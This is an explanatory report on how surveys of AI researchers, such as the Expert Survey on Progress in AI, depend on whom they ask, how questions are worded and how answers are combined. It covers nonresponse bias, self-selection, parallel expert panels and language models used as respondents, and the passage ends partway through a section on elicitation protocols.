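# How expert elicitation and surveys of AI researchers depend on who is asked, how the question is worded and how answers are combined

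## What expert elicitation is and which choices can change its result

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as numbers, usually probabilities or dates. People use it when a decision depends on something nobody can measure yet, such as the failure rate of an unbuilt reactor. A well-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks machine learning researchers, among other things, when machines will match or exceed people at all work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results. Researchers asked about all tasks gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines could do them better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For researchers asked about all occupations, the corresponding year was 2116. The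 two groups were randomly assigned from the same pool and answered within the same three weeks of October 2023.

The arithmetic behind both years is correct, but each year depends on choices about whom to ask, what to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. Changing any one of these choices can change the year.

### Why ask for judgments at all

Machines have never taken over all human work, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. Explicit models disagree widely. Among the model-based forecasts that Grace and colleagues list, the median year is 2052 for a model based on biological brains, 2064 for one that assumes engineers will emulate a whole brain in software, and later than 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights. Choosing the inputs for such models also takes judgment, though it is less visible.

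Katja Grace, who leads the survey, makes a related argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She argues that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already relies on a guess about harms and benefits. She thinks it should use a trustworthy quantitative model if one exists, but that otherwise the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to decide.

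People who build AI systems have no special training in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues concede this, calling their respondents experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. How much this matters depends on how the answers are used. Grace's other reason for running the survey is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A survey can refute that claim even if every forecast in it turns out wrong, because it only has to measure what researchers believe. Using the same answers to predict when something will happen also requires assuming that those beliefs are reasonably accurate, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating them as rough estimates.

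### Small panels and mass surveys

A structured elicitation typically uses a small panel, from a handful of experts to a few dozen. A facilitator briefs them, has them practice stating probabilities, questions them about their reasons and often lets them revise their numbers after hearing from the others. This can take each expert hours or days.

A mass survey sends one questionnaire to thousands of people, who have no facilitator to ask what a question means, so its designers have to find unclear wording before they send it. For ESPAI, which takes about 15 minutes to complete, AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud as they worked through draft questions to learn how they understood them.

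A panel is better than a large survey at catching misunderstandings and recording why people hold their views, but replacing two or three members may change the result. Replacing a few respondents matters less in a large survey, which also has enough people to test different versions of a question on different groups. That is hardly possible with a panel of twelve. Interviews are useful for understanding a disagreement, but they don't produce numerical estimates such as a curve of probability against time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports semi-structured interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of the leading AI companies.

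In risk and decision analysis, an "analyst" designs the elicitation, questions the experts and processes their answers, but in writing on intelligence work and forecasting, the analyst is often the person who makes the judgment. This report uses "analyst" only for someone who runs an elicitation or processes its answers. It calls the people who give the judgments experts or respondents, even where a source calls them analysts.

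### What one respondent's answer contains

Mara, an invented respondent, is asked in 2023 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. She gives a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090.

Mara's probabilities are degrees of belief. When she says 10% by 2030, she means she thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A quantile is the year by which she gives the event a certain probability, so 2030 is her 10% quantile and 2090 is her 90% quantile. Her 50% quantile, or median, is 2045, so she thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never.

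Mara gives a 40% chance that the event happens between 2030 and 2045, a 40% chance that it happens between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2090 or never, so it would be wrong to report that she "predicts 2045".

If we plot her three points with years along the bottom and probability up the side, and draw a rising curve through them, we get a cumulative distribution $F(t)$, the probability that the event has happened by year $t$. The quantile for a probability $p$ is the year $q_p$ at which $F(q_p) = p$. Many curves fit the same three points. Mara's answers are compatible with either a 55% or an 85% probability by 2060, so analysts who want the whole curve have to assume a shape for it.

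Mara can also describe the curve by giving either years or probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, she receives the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gives a year for each. In the fixed-years format, she receives years and gives a probability for each, perhaps 15% by 2033, 47% by 2043 and 70% by 2063. Both sets of answers could describe the same beliefs, and the format would make no difference if she had a settled curve in her head.

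"Median" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the 2016 wave, the median answers for the automation of all occupations were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The 100-year figure is a median in both senses, because each respondent gave the point at which the chance reached 50% and the analysts then took the middle answer. For the 2047 figure from the 2023 wave, the analysts instead averaged the respondents' curves and found the year in which the average passes 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls 2047 the survey's median, which is correct for the averaged curve but does not imply that half of the respondents named an earlier year.

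### From a population to a published year

Between "AI researchers" as a population and a single year in a newspaper there are seven places where somebody has to decide something.

1. Analysts choose the experts. ESPAI writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which makes publication the test of expertise.
2. They decide how the sessions run: alone or in a group, with or without a facilitator, with what briefing beforehand.
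3. They define the event. "All tasks" and "all occupations" are two such definitions.
4. They choose the form of the answer, for instance fixed years or fixed probabilities.
5. They combine the answers, by a mean, a median or some weighting of the experts.
6. They analyse the raw data, which includes discarding unusable answers, fitting curves and calculating intervals. (In ESPAI the curve-fitting comes before the combining.)
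7. They may repeat the study, and then have to decide what to keep the same. Zhang and colleagues reran the 2016 survey in 2019 with many questions reworded, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable for that reason.

ESPAI kept its questions almost unchanged from wave to wave. The 2016 and 2022 waves surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The 2023 wave added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the 2024 wave used the same six venues. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

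| Wave | Venues whose authors received invitations | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 |

The last two counts were made by different rules. The 2,778 includes everyone who answered at least one question. For 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 19,874 invitations led to 2,052 responses, and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed people they had invited by mistake.

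Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire, because software randomly chooses which question, or which version of it, they see at each stage. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the one about all occupations. Each respondent also judged four of 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or coding a payment site. AI Impacts points out that respondents answered, on average, 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, though some readers have taken the low answer counts as a sign that people skipped questions. Because questions are assigned at random, those who answer a given question are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. They may not resemble everyone who was invited, since only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part.

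Every question about timing asks for three year-probability pairs, as with Mara. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities format, always with 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, though AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses 10, 20 and 40 for the question about all tasks. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout, to limit confusion. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average the curves from both halves.

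### Uncertainty, disagreement, sampling error and sensitivity

A published year usually comes with some indication of spread, which readers tend to interpret as "how unsure the experts are". That phrase can mean four different things.

Mara's own uncertainty is the width of her curve, which rises from 10% to 90% over sixty years. Disagreement is the distance between her curve and other people's. Sampling error is how much the average would change if a different random sample had been drawn from the same population. Sensitivity to the method is how much the average would change if the same population had answered a differently designed survey.

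Averaging the curves blends uncertainty with disagreement. The averaged curve of 2023 gives a 10% chance by 2027 that machines can do all tasks. It would pass through that point if every respondent had said 10%, and also if one respondent in ten had been certain and the rest had ruled it out. For any average of this sort the blend is exact. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of respondent $i$'s distribution and $\sigma_i^2$ for its variance (the usual measure of squared spread). Then

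$$\text{variance of the averaged distribution} = \text{average of the } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

The average of the $\sigma_i^2$ measures personal uncertainty, and the variance of the $\mu_i$ measures disagreement. The averaged curve shows only their sum, so the individual answers are needed to tell them apart. That is why Grace and colleagues plot a random selection of individual curves behind the average. These curves lie far apart, and AI Impacts says in its summary of the results that individuals "disagreed a lot". Better definitions would not remove all of this disagreement. According to the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and researchers checked, disagreement remains substantial even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

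A confidence interval measures sampling error. A 95% interval comes from a rule that, over many random samples of respondents, would capture the average of the whole population 95% of the time. The interval can be very narrow even when other errors are large, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose 1,600 respondents each state how many years it will take for the chance of some event to reach 50%. Half say 10 years and half say 60. The mean is 35 years and the standard deviation is 25. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, $25/\sqrt{1600} \approx 0.63$, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 33.8 to 36.2 years. The interval is narrow, but every respondent's answer lies more than 20 years outside it.

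If another 1,600 people from the same population answer a reworded question about the same event, and half say 20 years and half say 90, the mean is 55 and the interval runs from about 53.3 to 56.7. The two intervals are far apart, but both are statistically valid because each describes how precisely the sample estimates the average answer to its own question. Four times as many respondents would halve the width of both intervals without reducing the disagreement within each group or the difference between the answers to the two wordings.

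Something similar happened in the real survey, where the confidence interval around the average curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and warn that respondents' predictions had not converged. The answer format made a large difference. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years ahead for respondents in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years ahead for those in the fixed-years format.

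Small panels, by contrast, tend to have obvious sampling error. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 59 specialists, some of them in AI, for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' median was 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%. That interval reflects the small size of the group, but it too leaves out any effect of how the question was worded.

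### Isolating one choice with a split sample

To measure how much a result depends on the method, analysts have to vary the method on purpose. They can't isolate the effect of one choice by comparing two published surveys, because the surveys usually differ in respondents, date and wording all at once. In a split-sample experiment, analysts write two versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent to one. The two groups are then alike on average in age, employer, optimism and every other trait, recorded or not. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, analysts can attribute the difference to the change in the question.

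People notice when they are asked both versions of a question, and many would adjust their second answer to fit the first. Splitting the sample so that each person answers only one version avoids this, but it leaves fewer answers per version and doesn't show how a particular person would have answered the other one. It also doesn't show which version produces answers closer to the truth.

Respondents in the 2023 wave answered a question about how much priority society should give to AI safety research. Half of them read a definition of this research with four examples, and the other half read the same definition with a fifth example, about biases in AI systems. The extra example made no difference, so the analysts pooled the answers. Null results like this show that not every change of wording affects the answers.

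In another pair of questions, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with and without the words "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts reports a mean of 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it, and a median of 5% for both. The means are consistent with each other, since the risk over all time cannot be smaller than the risk over the next 100 years.

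The method isolates the effect of a choice only if the versions differ in that choice alone. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart when asked in two ways. But according to AI Impacts, the people who gave the lower estimates first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". We can't tell from this comparison whether the examples, the answer format or both caused the gap. The questions that produced the years 2047 and 2116 have the same problem, since they differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations".

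## Choosing the experts

A published year or probability is an average of particular people's answers, so it can change with the people asked, even if the question stays the same. It depends on whom the analysts invite and which of those people choose to answer. The fewer people answer, the more any one of them can move the result.

### Who belongs on the list

There is no register of AI experts, so analysts need a rule for deciding who counts as one. ESPAI's rule is publication. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers of the previous year and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 people. Other analysts could apply the same rule and get nearly the same list. But the rule gives a student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the founder of a subfield, and it excludes people who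 build AI systems but don't publish.

Even a clear rule for choosing experts can be misapplied. According to Portfolio's figures, the analysts had invited 23% of the 2024 respondents by mistake.

Experts can also be chosen by prominence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey (LEAP) whose organisers look for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruit top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, influential policy experts, and key technical staff at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. This reaches people whom a publication rule misses. But two teams hand-picking "prominent" experts would probably pick different ones, and some people are prominent because they make striking predictions.

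The most obvious gap in ESPAI's list is researchers at the frontier companies. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks they are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that this affects the results, since academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, the company researchers missing from ESPAI will have seen systems that its respondents have not.

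So the years ESPAI forecasts are probably somewhat later than the whole field would give, though 25 interviews can't show by how much. Adding company staff wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. They know more about the newest systems, but they may overrate them because they have chosen to work on them and often have a financial stake in their success. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, even though LEAP recruits those companies' technical staff.

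### Testing how much the panel matters

With a small panel, the simplest test is to leave out one expert at a time. Suppose eight invented experts say how many years it will take for some event to reach a 50% chance, and their answers are 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 150. The mean is 35 years. Without the last expert it falls below 19, and without the first it rises to about 39. The median is 17.5 years, and it only moves to 15 or 20, whichever expert the analysts leave out. Anyone who publishes the mean of this panel is mostly publishing the opinion of one person. (That person may still be right.)

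Resampling, also called the bootstrap, extends the idea. The analysts draw eight answers at random from the eight they have, putting each one back after drawing it, so some experts can appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the mean, repeat this thousands of times and measure how much the means vary. The expert who said 150 is missing from about a third of these samples, since $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.34$, and appears at least twice in about a quarter of them. The mean therefore varies widely from sample to sample, and the analysts can report an interval that shows this spread.

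Both tests treat the panel as a fair sample from some larger pool, and neither can show how people outside that pool would have answered. To find out, analysts have to look for groups within the panel that answer differently, or put the same questions to a second panel. If they recruit the second panel by the same rule, a difference larger than the expected sampling error suggests that something else in the recruiting varied. If they use a different rule, the comparison shows how the choice of rule affects the answers.

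Energy research has useful data on how the choice of experts affects the answers, because several teams in the United States and Europe have separately asked specialists what the same technologies would cost in 2030. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) pooled three of these studies, converted the answers to comparable units and used regressions to separate the effects of the experts' backgrounds, reactor type and study design. Other things equal, industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher. American experts' median cost estimates were 22% lower than those of Europeans.

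For example, if academics expected a plant to cost \$5,000 per kilowatt, comparable industry experts would expect \$6,600. The elicitations were meant to estimate how much public research funding would reduce costs. On average, doubling the funding was associated with an 8% reduction. The choice between academics and industry experts thus made about four times as much difference as doubling the funding.

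Analysts can't use these percentages to correct other panels, because the effects differ between technologies. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2015) did the same kind of analysis for photovoltaics, using five studies and 65 experts, and found that neither employer nor nationality affected the central estimates. Experts interviewed in person, however, expected lower costs than those who answered online. Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini (2017) then combined 16 elicitations, covering 169 experts and five technologies, and looked mainly at confidence. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases. Academics and public-sector experts were generally less confident than industry experts, but the effects of employer and country varied from one technology to another.

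These experts were not randomly assigned to industry or academia, so the 32% may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Industry experts may know more about construction costs, or past overruns may have made them more cautious. The estimates for study design are even weaker, because design varies mostly between studies and 16 studies allow few comparisons.

One earlier nuclear study comes close to a test with parallel panels. In *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues (2012) questioned 30 American and 30 European specialists about the same kinds of reactor. The two groups largely agreed on which research governments should fund. Together with the 22% gap in expected costs from the pooled analysis, this suggests that panels can agree on policy even when their numerical estimates differ substantially.

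### Differences among AI researchers

ESPAI has enough respondents to compare groups directly. The table gives Grace and colleagues' main comparisons from the 2023 wave. "Extinction" means human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and "prior thought" means how much respondents said they had thought about the subject before.

| Groups compared | Answer compared | Result |
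|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate study in Asia / elsewhere | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 11 years earlier for Asia |
| Undergraduate study in Asia / Europe and North America | Median probability of extinction | 10% / 5% |
| Industry / academia | Median probability of extinction | 5% / 5% |
| Much prior thought / little | Median probability of extinction | 9% / 5% |
| The two original venues / the four added in 2023 | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | About 3 months apart |
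| The two original venues / the four added in 2023 | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | About 6 years apart |
| At least 1,000 citations / all respondents | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome | 59% / 58% |

The difference by region of study is the most solid of these. Some groups will differ by chance if enough are compared, but researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America. The year a survey forecasts for HLMI therefore depends on the share of respondents who studied in each region, which in turn depends on the venues sampled and the response rates. The reason for the regional difference is much less clear, since people who studied in different places may also differ in age, specialty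 and employer.

The 13-year fall in the 50% year for HLMI in the 2023 wave was not caused by the new respondents AI Impacts added when it expanded its invitation list from two venues to six. Their HLMI forecasts differed from those of respondents from the original venues by only about three months. For most of the 39 narrower milestones, the two groups were within half a year of each other, though they differed more on a few, such as beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years). They differed by six years on FAOL, but this is small compared with the 48-year fall in the FAOL forecast.

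The effect of prior thought is harder to interpret. The 9% figure among people who had thought a lot about the subject could mean that careful thought makes people more worried. It could equally mean that worried people think about it more, and Grace and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Giving extra weight to the "informed" respondents could therefore favor views shaped by careful thought, or it could favor people who were already worried.

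The result for industry is weak evidence of views at the frontier companies, because "industry" includes everyone from the staff of a leading AI company to a data scientist at an insurer. Staff at the leading companies could hold quite different views without changing the category's median.

### The people who do not answer

ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in 2024. The 2023 figure excludes dead email addresses, and including them would lower it to 14%. If the 19,874 addresses counted for 2024 include dead ones, the comparable drop is from 14% to 10%.

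AI Impacts points out that such rates are normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and the expected rate is near 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, about the size of ESPAI's list. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. A 15% response rate is therefore not a sign of carelessness, but the 15% who responded may still hold very different views from the 85% who didn't, which would bias the results.

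The size of the bias depends on two things, the share of people who don't answer and how different their views are. If $r$ is the response rate, and $\bar{y}_R$ and $\bar{y}_N$ are the average answers that respondents and non-respondents give or would have given, then

$$\text{average of respondents} - \text{average of everyone invited} = (1 - r)(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N).$$

When 15% of the experts invited to a survey respond, the survey's average is off from the average for everyone invited by 85% of the difference between respondents and non-respondents. If respondents put the risk of some disaster at 16% on average and non-respondents would have said 10%, the average for everyone invited is 10.9%, and the survey overstates it by about five percentage points. If the two groups would give the same average answer, a low response rate doesn't bias the result.

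Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, but Grace and colleagues compared the public profiles of 369 random respondents with those of 589 random non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and those with a background in Asia at 84%.

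For these traits, the analysts can check whether the imbalance matters, because they know how each group answered. Mostly it matters little. Well-cited researchers and people in industry gave answers close to everyone else's. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but make up only about a tenth of the field. The Asian shortfall does bias the result, in the direction of later dates. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question had studied in Asia. At 84% of the average response rate, their share of the people invited would be about 46%, and a rough correction for the missing seven points would bring the combined year forward by less than a year. (Statistical reweighting does this more carefully, and for several traits at once.)

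### The argument about self-selection

Critics worry more about existing fear of advanced AI, which public profiles don't record. People who have this fear may be keener to take a survey about AI's future, and if so, ESPAI will overstate how worried the field is. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post on the 2023 results, one reader argued that the roughly \$138,000 paid to respondents should have been spent differently. The reader wondered whether AI Impacts should instead invite a random 4,000 people and pay them more, perhaps \$100 each, to get a higher response rate.

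This is a sensible trade. At \$100 each, the smaller survey would cost as much as the real one if 35% of the 4,000 replied, and less if fewer did. With 1,200 replies, a rate of 30%, its confidence intervals would be about 50% wider than the real survey's, which is a small loss of precision if the bias shrinks. It is uncertain whether \$100 would raise the rate that far, but payment did raise it in AI Impacts' own pilot in 2023. AI Impacts offered \$50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another, and paid everyone after the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate.

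In January 2024 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the commenter by asking how large the bias might be in numbers. This is the right question, because almost nobody disputes that some bias exists.

Katja Grace answered the criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. She argues that most people can't decide whether to take part based on their views on risk, because the invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress. Recipients can open the survey before deciding, but only about 15% of those who open it leave without answering anything, and extinction first comes up on the third page. Of those who answer at least one question, 95% reach the end. Both medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest had also skipped the second question on extinction.

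She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little gave a median probability of extinction of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it.

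This disposes of the idea that a small band of committed worriers produces the 5%. It doesn't rule out a milder and more general tendency for people who see some risk to answer more often, including people who have hardly thought about it. A short calculation shows how much of that tendency the results could withstand. Let $s$ be the share of respondents who hold some view, and suppose that people with that view are $k$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. Then the share $p$ of all invited people who hold it is

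$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}.$$

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If people with this view were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 23%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17%. They would have to be five and a half times as likely to bring the share down to 10%, which is hard to believe given how bland the invitation was. The finding that many AI researchers see a serious risk is therefore robust.

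The 5% median on the same question is less robust. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, so the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if $k$ were greater than about 1.4. Such a value is plausible, since academics and people in industry differed by more than that in how readily they responded. The median might then fall only to 3% or 4%, which would make little practical difference, but the precise figure of 5% deserves less confidence than the FAQ suggests.

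### Different groups, similar questions

Comparing respondents with each other can't show how the results would have differed if other people had been invited. A few other studies used the same or similar questions with other people.

The closest thing to a second ESPAI panel is the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML and got 524 replies, a response rate of 20%. Their median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, more than twice as high, even though it surveyed authors from the same two conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the questions were similar but not identical, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the respondents or the wording.

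The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) deliberately compared different kinds of expert. Karger and colleagues brought together specialists on particular dangers, general experts on existential risk, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions. All three groups answered the same questions about possible disasters by 2100, first alone and then after debating in teams. Grace and colleagues report the final forecasts of the probability that AI causes human extinction by that year, based on answers from 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 general experts.

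| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' median, and the general experts' is more than twelve times as high. Karger and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the participants. The AI experts' interval overlaps with the superforecasters', but the gap between the superforecasters and the rest is too large and too consistent to be due to chance in who took part.

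Knowledge of AI can't fully explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, because the nuclear and biological specialists had no special knowledge of AI and their estimates were still much closer to the AI experts'. A more likely explanation is that the way people came to be in each group is related to the answers they gave. People who think catastrophes are likely are more inclined to make a career of studying them. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually correct. That habit may also serve them well on extinction, or it may fail there because extinction has no track record.

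The main question is therefore which group to trust, and the XPT can't settle it because the outcome won't be known until 2100 at the earliest. Weighting forecasters by past performance would favour the superforecasters, but it assumes that skill at short-range questions carries over to a question about the rest of the century. Until someone can test that assumption, a report of the XPT's result should give both numbers, 0.38% and 3%, and say which group gave each. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many people the organisers recruited from each group.

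Selection can have much larger effects than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI's general one on extinction. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers, and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2%. Self-selection is probably the largest cause of the difference, since the audience had chosen to attend a public event on the subject. The comparison can't prove this, because the wording had also changed slightly, the audience picked from ranges while ESPAI's respondents typed a number, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys. But it shows how worried a sample can look when its members know the topic in advance, which is why the vague wording of ESPAI's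 invitation matters.

### Language models as respondents

Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to use answers from large language models in place of people's. In the November preprint *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question on extinction, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

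The models' answers varied far less than those of any human panel in this section. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the 1,321 researchers who had been asked the same question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among models and 23.0 among researchers.

A small part of this contrast comes from the method, because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, whereas each researcher answered once. The intraclass correlation shows how much this matters. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between the models (strictly, between combinations of model and reasoning setting), as opposed to variation when the same model answers again. For a single run it was 0.54, so nearly half of the variation was run-to-run noise. Averaging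 $k$ runs removes much of the noise and raises the correlation to

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \, \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1},$$

which for $k = 5$ gives 0.85, the value Kauk reports. Working backwards, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points. That is still only a quarter of the researchers' spread.

The measurement is fairly repeatable and the models agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 241 people who had reasoned separately. Developers train the models on heavily overlapping text, which plausibly includes ESPAI's published results, and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. Kauk found references to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of the models' explanations, and he concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. An analyst who combined the models' 10% with the researchers'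 answers might well be counting some of the researchers twice.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If the errors of $n$ equally good respondents have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for this question, and nobody can while the true answer is unknown. But if it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth two independent respondents, and even at 0.1 they would be worth about ten. The formula applies to people as well. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same few places also share errors, and 2,778 of them are worth fewer than 2,778 independent minds. Their wide disagreement doesn't prove that they are independent, but at least they aren't all repeating one published figure.

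Answers also depend on which AI model is asked. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive ones, which tend to be more capable. Newer models don't give higher answers than older ones, but their answers are closer together. This could reflect a better understanding of their own abilities, or just more shared training data. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding the published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its answer changes.

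## Running the sessions

In a mass survey such as ESPAI, respondents answer alone and never learn what the others said. An expert panel usually follows a protocol, a fixed sequence of steps that sets what the experts read beforehand, when they write down their estimates, whether they talk to each other and whether they can change their answers afterwards.

Four well-known protocols start with private answers, which helps protect those first answers from groupthink and dominating personalities (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*). The protocols differ in what happens next and in how the facilitator, the analyst who runs the session, can unintentionally influence the result.

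### Separate interviews with test questions

In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, experts don't have to agree. Each expert answers alone, usually in an interview, without seeing the others' answers or revising their own. Besides the study's own questions, they answer test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. The analysts later use the test results to decide how much weight to give each expert.

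The World Health Organization used this method to estimate how much disease different foods cause. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the study involved 72 experts on 134 overlapping panels. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, facilitators held the sessions by Skype or telephone. They explained the study, asked the test questions, described the main task and then took the expert through a made-up example.

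The facilitator can affect the answers at each of these points. If poultry causes 60% of cases in the made-up example, some experts may start from 60% when they reach the real question. These facilitators told experts that the test questions were meant to reveal systematic tendencies in their judgments. If a facilitator stressed instead that the answers would determine each expert's weight, experts might give more cautious ranges.

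A large study needs several interviewers, who may explain things differently. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends keeping at least one member of the interview team the same throughout. It also mentions a study of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in which three teams followed the same instructions. These precautions should reduce the differences between interviewers, but they don't measure them.

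Training experts doesn't guarantee accurate answers. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes a study in three African countries that offered experts training sessions before their interviews. Every expert still failed the statistical test of accuracy, mostly because their ranges were too narrow. In an earlier American study, a large share of the experts passed. The American sessions took place in person, and in the energy studies, in-person sessions were associated with wider ranges. But the American and African studies had different experts and questions, so the setting may not explain the difference in results.

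### A group that agrees on one distribution

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is designed to produce a single distribution that the whole group can accept. According to O'Hagan's lectures on the method, experts first make judgments individually, and the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgments. The group then discusses the curves and agrees on joint judgments, and the facilitator fits a final curve to those.

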